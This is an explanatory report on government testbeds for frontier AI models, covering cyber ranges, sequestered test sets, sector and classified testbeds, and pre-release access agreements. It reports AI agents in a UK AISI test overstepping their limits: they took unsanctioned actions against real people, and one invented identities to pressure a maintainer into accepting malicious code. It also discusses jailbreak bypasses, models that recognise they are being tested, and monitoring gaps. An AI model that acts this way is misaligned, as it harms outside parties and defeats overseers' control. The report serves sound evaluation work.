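# Government testbeds for frontier AI models, and how the problems they find are reported and fixed

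## What a government AI testbed is

A government AI testbed is a facility where a public body runs advanced AI models on prepared tasks and records what the models can do. Most of this testing involves frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Some of it happens before the developer releases the model.

In a November 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier AI models, connected OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The model started with no login credentials, and its only goal was to recover the password hash, a scrambled but reusable form of the password, of an administrator account in the company's research domain. It succeeded in all 12 runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The median run took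 15.4 hours and cost $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test thus gave a model a goal and a budget, and measured its success rate, time and cost. The results came with caveats, because UK AISI had switched off the model's safeguards (the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help), no human defenders watched the network, and a router error let the model start closer to its target than the testers intended.

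### The definition, and where it strains

The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), which Senator Young and three co-sponsors introduced in the U.S. Senate in February 2026, defines a testbed as any physical or virtual facility or mechanism equipped for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing" of technologies, including AI systems. An open university laboratory fits this definition well enough, but the bill also tells officials to use classified testbeds at the National Laboratories where necessary, for autonomous offensive cyber capabilities and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It is unclear whether testing in a classified facility can meet all three criteria in the definition.

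Secret testing can be rigorous. Its staff can control the conditions, repeat the runs and invite criticism, though from a smaller pool of critics. Reviewers can miss errors even in a fairly open test. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design of the Zero Energy range, and UK AISI's own review still missed the router error, as Diario TI noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. UK AISI published the error, so readers can give the result less weight. If the range had been secret, only people with a clearance would have known to do so.

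A classified testbed cannot be transparent in the ordinary sense, and under the Senate bill even the unclassified work would be only partly open. Information a company marks as confidential would stay between the company and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, and would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Officials could publish aggregated information with the identifying details removed. A classified facility can still be transparent in a weaker sense, but only if it shares some information with a named audience or publishes some details of its tests. It can show its tasks and logs to cleared reviewers from another agency, and it can give a developer information about its own model. It can often publish the conditions of a test without the contents, such as the model version, the state of the safeguards, the number of runs and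 what the environment lacked.

"Replicable" means two things here. First, the same team can repeat the test. Language models behave differently from run to run, so the team should expect to reproduce a success rate, and a rate from a few runs is imprecise. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on an earlier simulated network, "The Last Ones". By May 2026 the figure for Mythos Preview on that network was 6 in 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to show whether the model, the set-up or luck made the difference. Second, somebody else can repeat the test. Outsiders can't, because they have neither the secret tasks nor a model with its safeguards off, but a second cleared laboratory could if the developer agreed.

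For government work, it is better to define a testbed as a physical or virtual facility equipped for rigorous and repeatable testing of a technology. Who can see its tasks, logs and mistakes is a separate question to ask about each testbed.

### The parts

Eight parts recur, whatever the subject of the test.

- The model under test is often a version that the public never gets. UK AISI can have a developer's misuse filters disabled, as it explained in AISI's *Incident Report* on a test of July 2026, because it wants to measure what the model can do and a refusal would hide that. If the question is how well the safeguards hold, they stay on.
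- Isolated computers, or a sandbox, keep the model's actions away from everything else. UK AISI sorts isolation along three axes: tooling (which tools the model may use and whether it may run code), host (whether it can break out into the machine underneath) and network (which outside systems it can reach, the internet included).
- The target environment is what the model acts on. In cyber tests this is a cyber range, a simulated network of machines and services. For AI office assistants, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's testing centre, built a replica of the Google Workspace suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files, as NIST (2026) told its advisers. CAISI could then measure how easily hostile instructions hijack an assistant at work there.
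- Tasks set the goal and the limits. A badly specified task spoils the measurement and sometimes more than that: in the July test, faulty prompts led agents to conclude that no solution existed within the rules.
- Tools for the model include a command line, attack software and a budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes. In Zero Energy the model worked from a machine running Kali Linux, a system packaged with security-testing programs. A small budget understates the model.
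- Scoring turns behaviour into a result. Zero Energy counted a run as solved only if the model supplied the correct hash, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. On "The Last Ones", UK AISI also counts completed steps out of 32, so a failed run still tells the testers something. Where tasks have free-form answers, another language model often does the grading, a practice that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers.
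- Logs record each step the model took. After the July test, UK AISI ran automated scans over the transcripts of all 122 runs and had experts read through them as well, and in this way found actions that no score would have revealed.
- Staff build the range, supply the expert knowledge and watch for trouble. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. A separate security team matters too. In July it was UK AISI's security monitoring that caught the first sign of misbehaviour, in the form of odd network traffic.

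Much of the software is public. UK AISI provides its evaluation framework, Inspect, for free and reports that other government institutions have adopted it. A government testbed differs from others mostly in its tasks, targets and access to models.

### Benchmarks, red teams, audits and sandboxes

People use several neighbouring words as if they meant the same thing, and the differences matter to anyone who has to judge a result.

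A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which makes scores comparable across models and over time. A testbed can run benchmarks along with much else. UK AISI keeps a narrow suite of cyber tasks and limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results are comparable, though it acknowledges that this understates what frontier models can do. By May 2026, two models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite. When a benchmark becomes too easy in this way, a testbed's staff can build something harder. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) is a borderline case. It is an open set of cyber ranges with software that deploys them, records the model's steps and verifies the results. It has nearly every part in the list above, but it is better described as a very elaborate benchmark because anyone can run it and it comes with no unreleased models or staff.

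Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing that looks for ways a system fails. A team can do it in a testbed or against a product already on sale, and what the team finds depends a good deal on who is on it and how long they keep at it. CAISI's automated red-teaming system is on the border between red-teaming and a testbed. It searches for attacks with an evolutionary algorithm, which varies the more successful attempts and tries again, and it measures how much effort each model takes to break. Because a fixed procedure replaces the human team, a testbed can repeat the red-teaming on the next model.

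An auditor checks an organisation's claims or conduct against a stated standard and gives an opinion. CursDeGuvernare reported that OpenAI had rated both of its Astra models at the critical level for cybersecurity under its own framework, and that the Zero Energy results support that rating. To that extent, the test served as an audit. But it could not show whether OpenAI then applied the controls its framework requires at that level, because a cyber range measures only the model. An auditor would have to find that out from documents and interviews.

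In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a company try out a new product for a limited time under supervision, usually with guidance on the rules and sometimes with relief from them. The European Union's AI Act provides for such schemes. They are unrelated to the isolated computers described above, which are also called sandboxes. A company joins a regulatory sandbox to bring a product to market lawfully, whereas a testbed exists to measure. The closest overlap is in CAISI's agreements with developers. According to NIST, the developers waive their terms of service so that government staff can try to break the models' safeguards. As in a regulatory sandbox, rules are suspended for a test, but here the company suspends its own rules for the government.

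### Why governments run their own

The best reason for a government to test models itself is that it has secret knowledge. To test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, the tester has to know which steps are hard, and a government will not give a company that knowledge for nuclear weapons or offensive cyber operations. CAISI set up a taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security, with members from the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and other agencies. The taskforce distributes its findings to partners in the national security community. The centre's own role is limited. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its successor's mandate as leading the unclassified evaluations.

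The second reason is independence from the developer. A company that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result, while a government can test rival companies' models in the same testbed. This independence is only partial, because US developers take part under voluntary agreements and the tester therefore depends on their goodwill. Governments also have their own interests. The same NIST mandate includes guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and assessing adversaries' systems. Those interests matter when reading the centre's reports on Chinese models, just as a company's interests matter when reading its report on itself.

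Test data should also be new to the model, because if the answers were in its training data, a high score may reflect little more than memory. NIST has begun an evaluation programme that uses blind test data for this reason, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. UK AISI used to adapt public "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden string. According to Ghanem (2025) in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, it moved to ranges of its own design chiefly because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic. Custom ranges also have the advantage of being new to the models. The Astra models solved Zero Energy the first time UK AISI used it, so they are very unlikely to have been reciting a published solution. Each detailed write-up of a range reduces this advantage, which is another drawback of transparency.

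Testing strictly requires a government only when it depends on secret knowledge. Private evaluators can be independent of developers and keep their tests private, and CAISI gets access to private benchmarks through agreements with outside organisations. An older proposal, *Creating an AI Testbed for Government* (Huang, 2022), called for a federal testbed for the AI models that US agencies buy to serve the public.

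The institutions are young and have changed their names often. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The United States also announced an AI Safety Institute in 2023, within NIST. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced in June 2025 that it would become CAISI, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* said its primary role looked "more or less the same". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

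### Flaws and incidents

Testers need to distinguish flaws from incidents because the two call for different procedures. A flaw is a repeatable defect in a model, its safeguards or the system around it, whether or not it has caused harm. An incident is an event that has caused harm or broken a control. An event that almost did so is a near-miss.

Flaws often exist without causing incidents. In December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that every system UK AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. Each bypass is a flaw even if no criminal ever uses it. The router error in Zero Energy was also a flaw, in the testbed itself. Because the range was cut off from the internet, the error did no damage beyond making the result less clear.

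In UK AISI's July 2026 test, the testers allowed agents internet access, and in 10 of the 122 runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but declared a security incident. That was correct under the definition above because the agents had gone outside the limits of the test, although the rejected code by itself was a near-miss.

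It is hard to tell whether the incident also revealed a flaw in a model. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, which ran 43 times in all, so the behaviour appeared in about one in five of its runs. That rate may not show that the behaviour is repeatable, because the runs were not independent of each other. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Some of the prompts were also faulty. UK AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other contexts. It could establish the incident from its logs, but establishing a flaw in the model requires reproducing the behaviour under clean conditions. The defects in the testbed were easier to identify, and included the faulty prompts and the lack of monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

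A high score on a dangerous task is a finding about a model's capability, not a flaw or an incident. GPT-6.2 Astra did what the testers asked with its safeguards off. If the public version did the same for an ordinary user with every safeguard on, that would be a flaw in the safeguards.

Someone who finds a flaw writes down how to reproduce it and sends this to whoever can fix it. There is usually some time to do this carefully if nobody is exploiting the flaw. With an incident, the first job is to stop it and the next is to work out who was affected. UK AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert and notified GitHub, the platform on which the agents had acted, before publishing anything. One event can require both procedures, with a notice to the people affected and a separate flaw report to the developer once the behaviour can be reproduced.

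## Kinds of testbed and what each can measure

A testing body chooses a kind of testbed before it writes any tasks, and that choice limits what it can find out. A model may label hidden images very accurately and still give bad advice in a power-grid control room, and a test of its hacking skill would measure neither ability. US and UK bodies use four main designs: hidden test sets, testbeds for a single industry, cyber ranges and other environments for agents (AI systems that use tools to act over many steps), and classified facilities. The designs differ in how the model is brought into the testbed, what it is tested on, what the testers score and who sees the scores.

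### Sequestered data: NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

Sequestered data is test data that the tester keeps to itself so that no developer can train a model on it. NIST's blind-data programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), announced on 27 July 2026, uses this kind of data. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists August as the planned start of the evaluation period. In 2019, NIST had already planned to run developers' video-analysis systems on hidden footage, using its own hardware, and to post the scores on a public leaderboard.

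AITE's participants are data providers and model providers. Data providers give NIST an original dataset that nobody else can get, along with a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do the task. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others. According to NIST's *FAQs*, any model that works with NIST's programming interface and meets the evaluation rules can enter. NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that is not secret. It tests models in the order they arrive. It plans to grow in four phases, from "a very limited number" of additional tests and models to hundreds of tasks and datasets.

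The programme opened with three tasks, all for vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text.

- In the quantum task, the model looks at 641 images of measurements from quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that trap individual electrons. For each image it gives the probability that there is no dot, one dot or two. The score is the mean squared error, so 0 is perfect. An algorithm produced the correct labels and four experts checked them independently, as NIST set out in the specification.
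- The genome task has 10,000 images of DNA sequencing data. Each comes with a list of variants, places where the DNA supposedly differs from a reference genome, and the model has to decide whether the whole list is correct. NIST averages two error rates, one for accepting wrong lists and one for rejecting correct lists.
- For the public-safety task, the model sees 3,000 sets of three video frames and answers yes or no: do they show a public safety event? NIST counts a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a miss and assumes that an event is really taking place in 1% of cases.

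NIST's *AITE Test Results* gives scores for one example model, which NIST's *AITE Overview* lists as an open-source model from autumn 2025. The model scored 0.27 on quantum dots, 0.56 on genomes and 0.069 on public safety (lower is better on all three). The results table includes confidence intervals but no baselines, which makes the scores easy to misread. On genomes, the model did worse than flipping a coin or accepting every list, either of which would score 0.5. On quantum dots, it did worse than a model that always gave each of the three states a probability of one third, which would score at most 0.22 by NIST's formula.

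The public-safety score of 0.069 is harder to interpret, because the results table labels it only as a "detection cost function value", which could mean either the raw cost or the final score. NIST's raw cost is 0.01 times the miss rate plus 19.8 times the false-alarm rate. The final score is the raw cost divided by 0.01, which is the raw cost of never raising an alarm, so it equals the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false-alarm rate. If 0.069 is the final score, the model did very well. It missed about 7% of events and raised no false alarms, since a single one in 3,000 trials would add at least 0.66. If 0.069 is the raw cost, the model did nearly seven times worse than one that never raises an alarm. Going by the specification, 0.069 is probably the final score. To save readers from having to work this out, a testing body that copies the design should print the score for always giving the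 same answer next to every result.

AITE measures models' performance on three tasks, none of which tests whether a model would help someone cause harm or whether an attacker could get past its safeguards. The public-safety task is about recognising emergencies. Defense One's (2026) description of AITE as a voluntary testing vehicle "focused on AI model safety analysis" is therefore misleading. NIST does have experience testing for harm. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set up a programme to assess risks and impacts, in which red teamers stress-tested models' safeguards. A sequestered test set could also include dangerous questions, but AITE's first three sets contain none.

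NIST will publish the results on a leaderboard that names each model and gives its scores and their uncertainty, which is more openness than most government testing offers. But the scores apply to a narrow range of conditions, and NIST warns that performance on its current tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data. NIST deliberately chose difficult regions for the genome test, so the error rate there is not the error rate across a genome. The public-safety test uses frames from scripted videos. When there is an event, the three frames mark its start, middle and end, so someone has already located it. The test therefore does not measure whether a model could find an event in live camera footage, as a dispatcher has to.

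### Sector testbeds: Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

A sector testbed tests a model under the working conditions of one industry. The US Department of Energy's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) launched two in 2026 with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

The earlier one, Mjölnir, dates from April. According to CESER (2026), it tests AI models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. A user uploads a model and runs attacks on it, some meant to manipulate its behaviour and others to extract private information. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave unsafely or expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in. Users can also compare how robust different models are. Suppose a utility has two models that forecast electricity demand equally well, but an attacker who alters a few temperature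 readings can shift one forecast by 2% and the other by 20%. An accuracy test would not reveal this difference, which gives the utility a good reason to choose the first model.

Users upload their models to Mjölnir, so it suits models that a utility or its supplier holds. A utility that rents a frontier model over the internet has no copy to upload. Mjölnir also can't show how well a model would withstand an attack that Mjölnir's designers have not included.

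In July CESER added Stormbreaker, which extends the testbed to large language models and agents. It covers power systems and operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. CESER argues that a test's result depends on the model, its system instructions, the user's prompts, written guidance for particular skills, the available tools and the environment. A conventional benchmark changes only the model, which is useful for comparing models but can fail to measure how a system will perform once a company deploys it and conditions change. Stormbreaker offers two ways to address this.

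The first method, "configuration transfer", means varying one or more components in a controlled way and measuring the effect. In the simplest version, the tester varies one component and holds the rest fixed. In an invented example, an assistant advises a grid operator after a power line fails. The tester runs the same model on the same simulated failure 100 times, and the assistant gives bad advice in 24 runs. The tester then changes only the instructions, so that the assistant has to name the sensor reading behind each recommendation, and it gives bad advice in 10 of the next 100 runs. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so the new instructions probably helped.

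The new instructions might not help a different model, though, and they might do harm if the sensors are faulty. A tester who varies one component at a time can miss effects that appear only when several components change together. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because six components with three options each give 729 configurations.

"Limit discovery" means making a scenario harder in steps until the model fails. In another invented example, an agent has to restore power on a simulated network after a storm. At level one, a single line is down and all the sensors work. The tester adds a second broken line at level two, a dead sensor at level three and a sensor that gives false readings at level four. The agent succeeds in all 20 runs at each of the lower levels, but at level four it cuts off a hospital in 11 of 20. Its limit in this scenario is therefore between levels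 three and four. An operator can use that finding, for instance by requiring a human to confirm any switching when two sensors disagree.

The limit depends on the order in which the tester adds difficulties. If the false readings had come at level two, the agent might have failed much earlier. The tester must also decide beforehand what counts as failure, since an agent that cuts off the hospital once in 20 runs has arguably failed too. These choices make limits hard to compare across testbeds, which is a drawback of not using a fixed set of tasks.

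CESER's announcement contains no scores, but a public benchmark gives an idea of what a grid test can measure. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (2026) gives each agent a fixed budget for checking which pairs of failures would overload a simulated network with 39 connection points. It separates agents that find a real problem and support it with evidence from those that guess, stop too soon or find a problem but can't fix it. Its simplified model of power flow leaves out voltage, so an agent could do well and still recommend a step that causes a voltage collapse. *PowerAgentBench-SS* lists a fuller model as future work.

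Such tests meet a practical need. *GridMind* describes AI agents that Argonne National Laboratory is developing for grid control rooms. *TAIGR*, an account of Idaho National Laboratory's work, reports that many vendors and equipment manufacturers at a workshop on AI in grid management acknowledged they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of the tools they were eager to sell. Idaho National Laboratory and its industry partners have since launched their own testbed hub.

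Even a very good simulation of a power grid leaves out the control-room operators who read the model's advice, and who may follow a bad recommendation or ignore a good one. A testbed that scores only the model can't measure this. To measure it, a utility would need to put real operators in a simulator with the model and watch what they do.

### Cyber ranges and agent environments

A cyber range is the usual way to test whether a model can attack a network. UK AISI's Zero Energy and "The Last Ones" are both cyber ranges, and their scoring is fairly objective because the model either completes a step or doesn't.

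A range can also test AI as the target of attacks. NLR, the US energy laboratory formerly known as NREL, uses its ARIES Cyber Range to red-team AI models that are supposed to detect attacks on groups of solar panels, batteries and similar equipment. Human testers carry out the attacks, and the score depends on how well the AI withstands them. The statement that "an AI was tested on a cyber range" can therefore mean that the AI was the attacker or the target.

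A testbed's main limitation is that it can't measure how a model performs in environments the builders left out. *CritBench* (2026), an open framework for testing AI agents in digital electricity substations, criticises existing cyber tests for concentrating on ordinary office technology such as websites and Linux machines. These systems often return detailed error messages that an agent can use to improve its next attempt. Industrial equipment uses specialised protocols and may give an agent much less help. A model that breaks into a simulated company might therefore get stuck in a substation, but nobody can know whether it would until a tester builds that environment.

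Some agent tests use a small environment instead of a whole network. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes one in which an agent works offline for at most ten turns with three tools, one of which reads local files such as a patient database. The researchers deliberately left out external guardrails so that they could see any unsafe action and attribute it to the agent. A tester can set up this kind of environment far more quickly than a range. This kind of test gives evidence about how an agent behaves over a short task with sensitive data, but very little about what it could do to a defended company.

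The experiment ran on Inspect, UK AISI's open-source evaluation software, which saves each team from having to write its own. The tester first specifies the task, including the input and the criteria for success. A "solver" then runs the model on the task. The solver may be a single prompt, or an agent that reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. When the model runs code or commands, Inspect can execute them in a sandbox. A "scorer" marks the outcome, and the software logs what happened. *READY or Not* (2026) lists these functions and uses Inspect to run its own method for judging workplace agents.

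Shared software makes it easier for another team to repeat a test, but it doesn't make two scores comparable. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also used Inspect for its agent tests. It limited each evaluation to 75 messages and used a metric called Pass@5, in which a task usually counts as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task in 20% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its Pass@5 is 67%. Pass@5 helps measure whether an attacker with several tries could succeed, while the single-attempt rate matters more to a company that needs an assistant to get things right the first time. A report on an Inspect test should therefore state the number of attempts, the message limit, the tools and the agent design.

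Inspect is widely used, though *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* calls it "not yet a universal standard". Harbor, another framework, packages each task in a container with a script that checks the result, and an adapter lets Inspect run Harbor's tasks. *READY or Not* points out that this kind of software records how an agent performed, but somebody still has to decide how much human oversight the agent needs in use and whether the evidence supports that level.

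### Classified testbeds

In a classified testbed, the tasks, the correct answers or the target environment are secret. Public documents on these testbeds cover nuclear weapons more than any other subject. In April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether it would share dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

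Testers need a secure environment because they can't send classified questions to a company's ordinary servers. When the model runs on computers cleared for that material, NNSA's specialists can ask what they like and judge the answers against what they know.

This kind of access is spreading. CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Executive Order 14409 has the National Security Agency judge models' cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark.

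A later NNSA project with Anthropic shows one way to pass on what testers learn when secrecy makes this difficult. The two wanted a classifier (a program that sorts conversations) that could distinguish a student's question about reactors from an attempt to learn how to build a weapon. NNSA had to keep some information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so neither could hand over its data. NNSA supplied a list of nuclear risk indicators and some example prompts. Anthropic used the examples to generate more than 300 synthetic prompts and ran the classifier on them, and NNSA checked whether it had sorted them correctly, according to Anthropic and FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

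Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier was 96% accurate in testing. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much Claude knows about weapons or what an expert could get out of it. A single accuracy figure also doesn't separate missed threats from false alarms, and people who really want a weapon may not write like the artificial prompts. Anthropic reported that early data from real conversations looked good, and it planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A useful list, a working filter and a method did leave the secret side of the work, though outsiders still can't check the list.

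The shortage of outside critics is more serious when one agency controls the whole assessment. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Liu objects that under the executive order the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. She proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while the government keeps the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Using them would add time and expense, however, and their government funding would make them less independent of the agencies than of the developers.

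### Choosing between them

A testing body does best to start from the claim it wants to make. To claim that one model reads genome images better than another, it needs a sequestered test set. The claim that an assistant is safe to use in a utility's control room is much larger, and no single design can support it. The utility might run Mjölnir's attacks on the models it holds, use limit discovery to find out where the assistant fails, and then watch operators work with it in a simulator. It makes sense to run the cheaper tests first, because a model that fails them may not need the expensive ones.

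Testing bodies can go wrong by choosing their questions to fit the testbed they have. A high score on AITE's genome task would show skill at reading sequencing images, but neither a high nor a low score would show whether a model adds to the risk of biological weapons. Likewise, a classified facility is worth its cost only if the tasks or answers are secret.

| Question | Design | Main cost | Blind spot |
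|---|---|---|---|
| Does it do a defined job better than other models? | Sequestered test set, such as AITE | New data with expert-checked labels | Performance on other data; misuse |
| Can an attacker fool it or extract private data? | Attacks on an uploaded model, such as Mjölnir | A copy of the model; keeping the attacks up to date | New kinds of attack; the system around the model |
| Will it fail in a control room? | Sector testbed with changing scenarios, such as Stormbreaker | A realistic simulator, industry engineers and many runs | How operators respond; failures nobody thought to simulate |
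| Can it attack a network? | Cyber range | Months of building (five for Zero Energy) | Anything the range lacks, often human defenders or industrial equipment |
| Will an agent misuse the access it has at work? | Small agent environment, for example in Inspect | Little to set up; staff time to read the logs | Longer tasks and richer tools |
| Would it help someone build a nuclear weapon? | Classified testbed | Cleared staff, secure computers and the developer's cooperation | Errors that only a few cleared people could notice |

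## How governments get access to models before release

Developers hold their models, so a government can test one before release only if the developer agrees to share it or a law compels it to. The United States relies on agreement. The European Union has legal powers over general-purpose models, though they suit released models better than unreleased ones. In both places, "access" can mean anything from a customer account to a complete copy of the model, and the kind of access limits what testers can conclude.

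### What each level of access permits

A tester who gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent has shown that the model can do it, whatever the level of access. A failed attempt is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge, it may have refused, or the tester may have prompted it poorly. Deeper access is useful mainly because it helps rule out the last two explanations.

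A tester using a public interface sees what any customer sees, which is enough to find flaws in the safeguards. Before release, a developer can open the same interface to the government alone. The more attempts a tester makes, the more precisely they can estimate how often an attack works. Suppose a tester tries one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the safeguards) 300 times, independently, and it always fails. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 straight failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 1%. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts might still succeed up to ten times on average, and the 1% limit applies only to that jailbreak. A developer can also change the model behind an interface without telling anyone, so the tester should ask for a fixed version.

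A version with reduced safeguards lets the tester measure what the model can do when it isn't refusing. If a model completed 2 of 50 hacking tasks with its safeguards on and 30 with them off, the safeguards would be limiting a capable model, so the testers should attack them next. If the second figure were 3, the model would look weak at these tasks with or without safeguards. A developer can easily switch off a filter, but the refusals trained into the model remain, and removing those usually takes a separately trained version. A test report should state which of the two the developer removed.

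Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but developers often hide or summarise it. A tester who can read all of it can often tell whether a model failed because it lacked a fact, declined the task or ran out of tokens. The reasoning may also include a remark that the task looks like a test, in which case the model might behave differently in ordinary use. However, the written reasoning may leave out some of what produced the answer.

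Fine-tuning is further training on examples that the tester chooses. It can remove refusals and bring out skills that prompting missed, so a failure after serious fine-tuning is better evidence that the model lacks a skill than a failure after prompting alone. Fine-tuning is also the right test when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

The deepest access is to the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. A tester who holds them can do everything described above, study the model's internal activity as it works, and be sure that nobody alters the model during testing. But if someone steals the weights, the developer can't get them back. Even with the weights, a team that fails to get the model to do something has shown only that it couldn't do so with the time and skill it had.

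Where a model runs does not determine what testers can do with it. Officials can prompt a sealed copy on classified computers without being able to fine-tune or inspect it. A claim that a government had "full access" is incomplete unless it states what the testers could do with the model.

### Time, confidentiality and security

A dozen consecutive runs on UK AISI's Zero Energy range would take more than a week at the median pace, and the range took months to build. A testing body that gets a model for a few weeks therefore needs to prepare its tasks in advance and leave some days at the end to repeat tests on anything the developer has fixed. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI*, a set of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien report that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies gave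 them.

The developer also has to choose which version of the model to give the testers. An early version leaves time to fix problems but may differ from the released product. A nearly finished one is close to what customers will use, but by then the company has probably set a launch date and will be reluctant to move it. If there is time, the testers should run the full test on an early version and repeat a shorter form of it on the final one.

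Developers have trade secrets, such as a model's abilities, launch date and hidden reasoning. The test logs are also sensitive, because a rival could use a large collection of a model's outputs to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. The same logs can reveal government secrets, such as the questions its testers ask about weapons. An agreement should settle who may read the logs, how long each side keeps them and what either may publish. If the government holds the weights, the agreement should also require isolated machines, vetted staff, a record of every access and deletion of the weights when testing ends.

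### The US testing agreements

In the United States, developers arrange pre-release access with NIST's testing centre. OpenAI and Anthropic have let the government test models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida. In May 2026 the centre, then called CAISI, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also says the parties had renegotiated the earlier partnerships, presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic, to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan.

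By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The total seems to include tests done after release, and NIST gives no breakdown, so we can't tell how often CAISI saw a model early enough to affect its launch.

NIST reports that developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so CAISI can often measure what a model is capable of as well as what it refuses to do. The announcement does not mention fine-tuning or weights. Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS taskforce, and the agreements support testing in classified settings. In principle, this means a developer does not have to negotiate with each agency separately. The announcement does not set a minimum testing period or require developers to submit every new model.

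### Executive Order 14409, section 3

President Trump ordered a second route on 2 June 2026, for models with advanced hacking skills. Section 3 of his order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the four-step route, in consultation with NIST and others.

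1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
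3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

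The order counts the 30 days back from the release to other trusted partners, which may come much earlier than public release. Much of the press, including Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, counted them back from public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Under the order, government access could begin on 2 August. On the press's reading, it would begin on 1 September, the same day the banks and power companies get the model.

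Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer who offered three would still comply with the order. An unsigned draft from May allowed up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. There is a gap between steps 2 and 3, because officials need some access to run the benchmark before they know whether a model is covered. The order does not specify whether that access counts towards the 30 days.

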